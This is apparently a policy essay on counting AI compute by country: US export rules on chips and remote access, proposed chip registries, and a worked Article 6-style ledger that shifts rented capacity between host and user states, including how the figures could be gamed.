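The January 2025 framework, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, went further and set numerical limits for most of the world. It divided countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use within that group without a licence. China and the other embargoed countries remained barred from buying them. Every other country, including India, Poland and Malaysia, received the same allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, in total for 2025 to 2027.

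*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) converts the national allocation into 49,901 H100 chips. The same allocation would cover 21,987 of the newer B200s, so a national total counted in chips means little unless it specifies the model. Any conversion between chips is also approximate, because a chip that is better at one kind of task can be worse at another.

The allocation looked like a limit on the chips in a country, but several kinds of purchase fell outside it:

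- A buyer could acquire the equivalent of 1,699 H100s a year under a notification procedure.
- A company that met strict security conditions could become a "national validated end user", with its own allocation in each country where it was approved, rising to about 320,000 H100s in 2027.
- If a government gave the United States security assurances, its country's allocation could as much as double.

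If Malaysia had used its full basic allocation and three validated companies had each used theirs, about 1,010,000 H100 equivalents would have stood in the country, but only 49,901 would have counted against its limit. As a measure of Malaysia's compute, the official figure would have been too low by a factor of about twenty. The framework left out the companies' chips deliberately, because it was meant to control the risk of diversion and reward secure data centers.

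To get a general authorization to build data centers abroad, a company from one of the favoured countries had to meet limits based on ownership. The limits applied to all the AI compute that its corporate group owned, including parents and subsidiaries. No more than 25 per cent of that compute could be outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7 per cent could be in any one country outside them. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. The Japanese owner in the example would have needed about 143,000 chips worldwide to put 10,000 in Malaysia. If a different company operated the chips, the operator needed authorization too.

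The customer's nationality also mattered when buyers in the favoured countries imported chips without a licence. These buyers had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the group enough compute to train the most advanced models. This condition did not change any country's total. If a Malaysian bank had rented 5,000 chips in Japan, they would not have counted against Malaysia's allocation, but 5,000 chips in Malaysia would have counted even if a Japanese bank had rented them.

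The limits never took practical effect. Companies were to comply with the framework from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration did not formally rescind the framework until the rule of November 2026. In the meantime, the older headquarters test stayed in force, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters in guidance of 31 May 2026 to keep seeking licences for chips meant for companies from embargoed countries.

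### Renting across a border, from November 2026

The headquarters test still applied only to companies that acquired chips. The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this limit to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which the bureau concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. The bureau reaffirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import 10,000 chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

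The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, another embargoed country or Macau. The bureau decides case by case. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it described the aim as aligning the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is now the US administration's official term for AI.)

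Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. At Harithas's conversion rate, that is about 758 H100s. The 10,000 chips in the example far exceed this, so supplying them for this customer would require a licence. Because the customer's ultimate parent is Chinese, the Singapore address, the Japanese owner and the American operator would not remove that requirement.

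The rule also covers changes after the sale. If the data center served local banks and took on the Chinese-owned customer a year later, whoever made that change would need a licence. Data centers that already supplied such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

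Of these rules, this one comes closest to assigning compute to the user's state, but it produces no national total. The threshold applies to each data center, or to several linked closely enough to work as one. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unlinked data centers in different countries, it would have 7,000 in all, but none of the ten would cross the threshold. Only someone who collected the figures from all ten would know the total, and the threshold itself does not require anyone to collect them.

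The same rule still uses location and ownership for other purposes. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion. Chips for companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. An exporter may therefore have to establish the host, owner and user of a single shipment, each of which can lead to a different requirement.

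A headquarters test also has drawbacks. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent may run a harmless business and have no contact with the Chinese government, but its rented chips still count as Chinese under the test. Data centers also have to investigate who owns their customers, which is slow and sometimes inconclusive. Relying on the customer's own address would be easier to administer, but customers could evade it much more easily.

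### Declared data centers and chip registers

Proposals for international agreements mostly go back to counting compute by location, because an inspector has to visit a building. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart consider arrangements in which governments declare their data centers and inspectors check the declarations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that favors halting the development of superhuman AI, has published a draft agreement along these lines. It would limit the size of training runs and require states to keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s in declared, monitored facilities.

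Under both designs, Malaysia would declare the cluster in the example. Neither design transfers rented capacity to the account of the user's state or pairs an entry by the host with an entry by the user. The draft agreement's main purpose does not require either, because if nobody may carry out a training run above a certain size, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing, whatever the customer's nationality.

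Whether compute is counted by location or by user would matter under an agreement that capped each state's total computing capacity. Suppose two states are each allowed 100,000 chips, and each has that many on its territory. If one rents 40,000 chips from the other, inspectors who count by location will still find 100,000 in each state, even though one can now use 140,000 and the other only 60,000. The problem is worse if the state hosting the rented chips has not joined the agreement, because its chips might not appear in any declaration.

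In 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed an international register of AI chips, in which sellers and resellers would report each transfer. Like the Kyoto registries with their serial numbers, it could ensure that no chip had two registered owners. It would give totals by owner state and, if it included addresses, by host state. But renting a chip does not change its owner or address, so totals by user state would require other information.

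Cloud operators are the obvious source of data on who uses compute. Richardson and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal by Heim and colleagues for operators to record how AI companies use compute, check those companies' commitments and help enforce regulations. If operators reported how many chips each customer used and for how long, a government could add up what its companies rented abroad. Customers would object to revealing their business plans to foreign authorities, and an operator might not know a customer's ultimate parent if the customer had hidden it. The reports would also not settle which state should count the chips.

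The abandoned US framework contained something like a paired entry, but only for chips that physically moved. Chips that left a country stopped counting against its allocation, and re-exports counted against the allocation of the country that received them. If a Malaysian company had shipped 5,000 chips to Brazil under ordinary licences, Malaysia's total would have fallen by 5,000 and Brazil's would have risen by as many. If it had kept the chips in Malaysia and rented them all to a Brazilian customer, neither total would have changed.

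## A corresponding adjustment for compute: a worked ledger

If a Malaysian company kept 5,000 chips at home and rented them to a customer in Brazil, a paired entry would lower Malaysia's total by 5,000 and raise Brazil's by the same number, as if the chips had moved. The ledger below adapts the rules of Article 6 to such rentals. It is a thought experiment that no government has proposed, although researchers have suggested several of its parts.

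With the reversed signs that paragraph 9 of the UNFCCC guidance prescribes for units other than tonnes, the formula for compute is

adjusted compute = chips on the territory − capacity assigned to users abroad + capacity used abroad.

All three quantities need the same unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. According to its *FAQ*, it divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. If the host used that factor and the user rounded it to 2, then for a rental of 10,000 TPUv7s the host would subtract 23,000 H100 equivalents and the user would add only 20,000. Both states would therefore have to use the same conversion table.

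Epoch AI has already done something similar for companies. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes separate tallies of chips sold, owned and used. Chips that Anthropic rents from Google count as Google's in the tally of owners and as Anthropic's in the tally of users, and Epoch leaves them out of the figure for Google's own AI lab. But the tally of owners does not cover which countries the chips are in, so turning these figures into national accounts would require more data.

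### Four ways to record one rental

Suppose host state H has 100,000 reference chips on its territory, and companies from user state U rent 30,000 of them. U has 200,000 chips at home, so the two states have 300,000 in total.

| Who adjusts | H's account | U's account | Sum | Chips that exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70,000 | 230,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Neither | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
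| Only U adds | 100,000 | 230,000 | 330,000 | 300,000 |
| Only H subtracts | 70,000 | 200,000 | 270,000 | 300,000 |

If neither state adjusts, both count by location. If only U adds, both count the rented chips. If only H subtracts, 30,000 working chips are missing from both accounts.

Double counting can happen even when one organization keeps all the figures. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its estimate for "Other" owners. This made its total about 1 million H100 equivalents (around 5 per cent) too high until Epoch corrected the error in April 2026.

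To see which mistake matters most, suppose an agreement limits H to 70,000 chips and U to 230,000. If both adjust, each is exactly at its limit.

If only U adds, H seems to be 30,000 over its ceiling. H might switch off 30,000 chips to comply, leaving 270,000 running in the two states, which would be wasteful but would break no limit.

If only H subtracts, H seems to comply and U seems to have room for 30,000 more chips. If U installs them, the two states together have 330,000 chips, while both report that they are within their ceilings.

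If neither adjusts, H seems to be 30,000 chips over its ceiling and U 30,000 under. H might remove 30,000 chips that its own companies were using, and U might install 30,000. The total would still be 300,000, but companies from U could use 260,000 chips, 30,000 more than U's ceiling.

The two-country carbon example had the same weak point, because the climate suffered when only the user adjusted. Under a ceiling on emissions or chips, the dangerous error is to subtract an amount from one country's total without adding it to the other's.

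### Which state makes its entry first

The state that subtracts has to make its entry second. With carbon that is the user state, but with compute it is the host, which can remove capacity from its own account only after the user state has accepted it.

The order changes because the states are transferring different things. An ITMO carries the credit for an emission cut, and a host that sells one gives up something it could have used. A rental under the compute ledger transfers the capacity itself, which takes up room under the ceiling of whichever state counts it. Under Article 6 the host therefore has to consent, and here the user state does. The rental from H to U would go as follows:

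1. The operator of the data center tells H's government how many chips it is renting out, for how long and to whom.
2. H notifies U.
3. U checks that the customers are its companies, accepts the capacity and adds 30,000 to its account.
4. H subtracts 30,000.

If U refuses or does not answer, the chips stay on H's account. After U makes its entry and before H makes its own, both states count the chips and their accounts add up to 330,000, which does no harm under a ceiling. If H made its entry first, the accounts would add up to 270,000 until U made its own, and H could use the gap to install more chips.

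H has a reason to insist on U's acceptance, because until U accepts, its companies' rentals count against H's ceiling. H could forbid its data centers to start a large rental without that acceptance. But this incentive works only if H's ceiling is tight. With a ceiling of 150,000, H would lose nothing by leaving the 30,000 on its own account, and U's companies would gain capacity that never counted against U's limit, which is the compute equivalent of hot air. To prevent this, U would have to require its companies to report what they rent abroad, whatever H does.

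Some states would rather have a high total, for example to attract investors or to win a larger vote in an international body that weighted votes by compute. The danger is then that U adds the 30,000 chips but H doesn't subtract them, so both states claim them. U would have to wait to add them until H had subtracted them. In every case, the state whose position gets worse should make its entry first, and the other state's entry should depend on it.

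A government might also want a low total for inspectors and a high one for investors, so no fixed order of entries would be safe. States could instead use a common registry that makes both entries at the same time, once both states have confirmed. Until then, the chips would still count toward the host's total, and the sum would be correct. The drawback is that a central system could hold up a transaction between two governments, which the Parties to the Paris Agreement did not want for carbon.

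### What the ceilings would measure

No such ceilings exist, but researchers have begun to describe them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their production of robots and compute, and companies buy and trade permits to build them. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a US cap of 5 billion H100 equivalents for 2032.

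These permits resemble Kyoto's allowances more than Article 6's adjustments. They apply when a company builds a chip, so renting the chip to a foreigner later would not change any country's position. This is simpler than keeping a ledger of rentals, but it limits how much compute a country builds rather than how much its companies can use.

The reviewer sees no obvious formula for such caps that both the United States and China would accept. They would also have to agree on what to measure as part of the same negotiation. H would want its ceiling to apply to adjusted compute, because the adjustment subtracts 30,000 chips from its total. U would prefer a count by location, which leaves those chips out of its own total. If the negotiators agreed on the numbers before the definition, the choice of definition would in effect move one country's ceiling by 30,000 chips.

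### Why a count on one date is not enough

Suppose inspectors count chips and rentals every 31 December. A company from U that rents 12,000 chips from January to March has none on that date. Had the inspectors chosen 1 February, they would have found 12,000. Neither figure describes the year well. A better unit is the chip-year, meaning one reference chip available to a user for one year:

12,000 chips × 3/12 of a year = 3,000 chip-years.

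A company can also plan around the date of the count. If it rents the 12,000 chips all year except for the last three days of December, it has about 11,900 chip-years but a count of zero. A state that wants a high total can rent 12,000 chips for just the day of the count, which is only about 33 chip-years.

Operators can calculate chip-years from their records by dividing the chip-hours they have sold by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the same conversion to estimate Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2024. Anthropic was then spending an estimated $3.58 billion a year on cloud compute at about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour, which would pay for roughly 209,000 H100 equivalents running all year.

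Chip-years also avoid the mismatches between years that complicate carbon accounts, because nobody can store an hour of computing. If a chip sits idle in March, its user cannot run it twice as much in April, so host and user always record the same capacity for the same months.

A yearly total hides peaks, though. A company that rents 36,000 chips for one month uses 3,000 chip-years, the same as one that rents 3,000 chips for a year. Governments that fear a sudden, very large training run would want a second limit, on the number of chips a state's companies can use at any one time. Operators would have to keep continuous records to show how many were in use.

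Cloud customers can rent chips by the hour, so U's government could not approve each contract before it began. It could instead accept in advance up to, say, 40,000 chips for companies on a list. Operators would report each month, and the states would enter the totals. In a month of 730 hours, the 30,000 chips provide 21.9 million chip-hours, or 2,500 chip-years.

Very small rentals could stay in the host's count to limit the paperwork. But a customer might then split a large rental into many small ones, as it could under the US rule of November 2026, unless operators added up everything one corporate group rented from them. Even then, the governments would learn of a peak only weeks after it passed.

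### Subleases and identifiers

The company that rents chips from the operator may not be the one that uses them. Epoch reports that Microsoft rents some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers.

Say the companies from U sublet 10,000 of their 30,000 chips to a company from state V. If the ledger ignored resales, as Article 6 does, the entries would be:

| State | Entry |
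|---|---|
| H | −30,000 |
| U | +20,000 |
| V | +10,000 |

If U had already added all 30,000 chips, it could lower its entry to 20,000 only after V had accepted the other 10,000. Otherwise, neither U nor V would count those 10,000. If the subtenant came from H, the 10,000 chips would return to H's account in the same way.

The states need identifiers to follow a chip through these contracts. Each identifier has to include the host state, the site, the chip and the period. The period is needed because a chip can serve a company from U in March and one from V in April, whereas a tonne of emissions is avoided only once.

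Several proposals would supply the chip part of the identifier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would give the most advanced chips unique numbers and have producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a registry. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which each sale would also update the chip's location. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and find that seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on compute use.

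The rental ledger could refer to such a registry without replacing it, following a model from Article 6. The annual table in UNFCCC's *Matters relating to cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2* (2024) has one set of columns for an ITMO's identifier and another for the underlying credit's number in a different registry.

But an operator may move a customer's work from chip to chip during the day, so it cannot always give serial numbers for a rental. It could instead report the rental as a share of a pool of chips, and inspectors would check that the shares did not add up to more than the pool could deliver. H's 100,000 chips can provide at most 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If operators reported 30 million for U, 25 million for V and 20 million for H's own companies, at least 3 million of the reported hours would be false.

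Scher and Thiergart propose a related check, "compute accounting", for a different purpose. A data center would record what its chips did, inspectors would test that record, and the data center would show that too few chip-hours were left for a forbidden training run. The same record could supply the hours for the rental ledger.

The states would also have to agree on who the user is when a company sells an AI model's answers rather than time on chips. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run partly on cloud services where Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to them. Epoch counts the compute used for these sales of Anthropic's models as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. It does not count the comparable compute for OpenAI's models as OpenAI's, because before 2026 OpenAI booked only a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the chips. This choice may change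 the estimates of the two companies' compute by 10 to 25 per cent.

These companies are all American, so the choice does not affect national totals based on company headquarters. It would if a French developer licensed its model to an American cloud company. A reasonable test is to count as the user whichever company can decide what the chips run. A bank that sends questions to a model would not be the user, because it could not redirect the chips to another task. In the French example, the chips would count as American if only the cloud company could redirect them. Applying the test requires access to contracts, and some contracts will divide control between two companies.

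### Users and hosts outside the agreement

Suppose the 30,000 chips go to companies from state X, which has not joined the agreement and has no account in the ledger. If H subtracted the chips, nobody would add them, so they have to stay in H's account.

Article 6 can treat outside buyers such as airlines differently because the host adds to its own account when it sells to them, and an addition is safe under a ceiling even if no Party subtracts. With compute, H would subtract instead.

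Customers from X would thus use up part of H's ceiling, and H might charge them more or turn them away. That gives X a reason to join, but perhaps a weak one, since a member must accept its own ceiling. Members could also refuse to rent to outsiders. Among the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, only *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict cloud access for states that have not joined.

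The reverse case is harder. If companies from U rent 50,000 chips in X, U should add them to its account even though X makes no entry. Including its rentals in H, U's account would then rise to 280,000, and the accounts of H and U would total 350,000. This total is right because users from the two countries have 350,000 chips available, although only 300,000 are located there.

U has little to gain from finding those 50,000 chips, and X will not send it any records, so the entry depends on what U's companies tell their own government. If they can leave those chips out, every company short of capacity has a reason to rent in X. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about supervising AI through cloud companies: unless many countries take part, the work may move to places with less oversight.

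### Withdrawals, mismatches and secret contracts

U might accept 30,000 chips for a year and then, after eight months, find itself close to its ceiling. If the ledger followed the Baku rule on changed authorizations, U would keep the 20,000 chip-years its companies had already received, and only the remaining 10,000 would return to H.

But if the customers are still using the chips, H would have to end their contracts or find room for 10,000 chip-years under its own ceiling. A notice period of several months would give the operator time to find other customers.

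H can also take back the compute, whereas a host country can't undo a physical emissions cut once it has transferred the tonne. The rented chips remain on H's territory, and H's government could order the operator to cut off companies from U overnight. The ledger would then have to return the capacity to H from that day on. Because of this risk, 30,000 chips in H are worth less to U in a crisis than 30,000 at home, although both count equally towards U's ceiling.

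When the two states' reports differ, H should be able to subtract only the amount both confirm. If H reports renting 30,000 chips to companies from U and U acknowledges 25,000, the other 5,000 stay in H's count until the states resolve the difference. If U reports 35,000 and H reports 30,000, H subtracts 30,000 and U's higher figure stands for now.

This is stricter than Article 6, under which Parties are only asked not to use ITMOs with inconsistent records. It is also less fair to H, which may have reported honestly. But H has the operator's invoices and a strong interest in producing them, whereas nobody would have reason to correct an error that lowered the total.

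The rule also has to cover missing reports. Article 6's automated check can find that two reports agree, that they conflict, or that the information needed to compare them is missing. H should be able to subtract only when the reports agree. If a missing report counted as agreement, U could let H subtract by filing nothing.

The two governments could also agree on a false number. If U had spare room under its ceiling, it might accept 40,000 chips on its account when its companies rented only 30,000, and H could install another 10,000. The accounts would match and the total would stay within the sum of the ceilings, but U would in effect have sold H part of its ceiling and called it a rental. If states want to allow such trades, it would be more honest to run an open market in allowances.

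Some of the evidence would be commercially sensitive. Heim and colleagues find that cloud companies can use the billing information and basic technical data they already hold to work out how much compute a customer has used, without seeing its code. The ledger would need the number of chips, the hours of use and the customer's nationality, but not what the customer used the chips for.

If only one large AI company from U rents compute in H, even a published total of 30,000 reveals the size of its contract. To avoid this, the states could publish the figure a year late or combine the figures for several hosts. A small technical body could still compare the detailed entries, as the UN secretariat does under Article 6. Rival governments may be less willing to trust a common body with their AI companies' contracts than with carbon trades.

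### Chips that nobody declares

None of these rules would reveal a chip its owner had hidden. If H had another 20,000 chips in an undeclared data center, H and U could still agree on every rental, and their accounts would still add up to 300,000. Similarly, a corresponding adjustment for carbon cannot show whether a project cut emissions.

The gap could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and it attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. The chips' locations are even harder to trace. Epoch's survey of large data centers had located only 15 per cent of the chips, though it did not look for small sites.

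Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A state could therefore hide the 20,000 chips more easily in ten buildings than in one. Doing so would violate the 16-chip limit in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, but inspectors would have to find the buildings to enforce it.

States would need a reliable physical count of chips before moving rented capacity between accounts. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power consumption data, inspections and whistleblowers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare a registry of chip production with factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. This is promising for new chips because so few factories make them,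 but chips bought before the registry began are a bigger problem.

### Counting by location alone

A simpler system would leave out the paired entries. Each state would report the chips on its territory, and only that figure would count towards its ceiling. The state would also report the capacity that foreign companies rent there as a memo item, which does not change the total. H would report 100,000 chips, with a note that companies from U use 30,000 of them. Anyone could then work out the adjusted figures.

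The case for this is strong because an inspector can count chips in a building but can't see who ultimately owns the customer. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, says that states can verify the amount and at least the rough location of compute now or soon. The total also stays right when the information about users is wrong. If H's memo item were 20,000 instead of 30,000, the two states would still report 300,000 chips. In the paired ledger, one false subtraction can make room for new chips.

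If states want to limit the world's total compute, counting chips by location is enough, as it is for a ban on large training runs, because it doesn't matter which account includes a chip as long as one does.

Counting chips by location is not enough if states want to limit how much compute each rival can use, since U could meet a ceiling of 200,000 chips while its companies used 230,000. The memo item would show this but not prevent it. States could limit the memo item too, for example by allowing U's companies no more than 20,000 chips abroad. But then U would have the same reason to under-report as in the paired ledger, and the other states would again depend on customer records from operators and companies.

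Annual reporting under Article 6 started slowly, which is a reason to begin with the simpler count, by location. If a state failed to report its rentals, the notes would have a gap but the total would still be complete. Meanwhile, operators and governments would collect the data that paired entries need. If the hosts' and users' figures matched for several years, states that wanted ceilings on use could make the adjustments binding.
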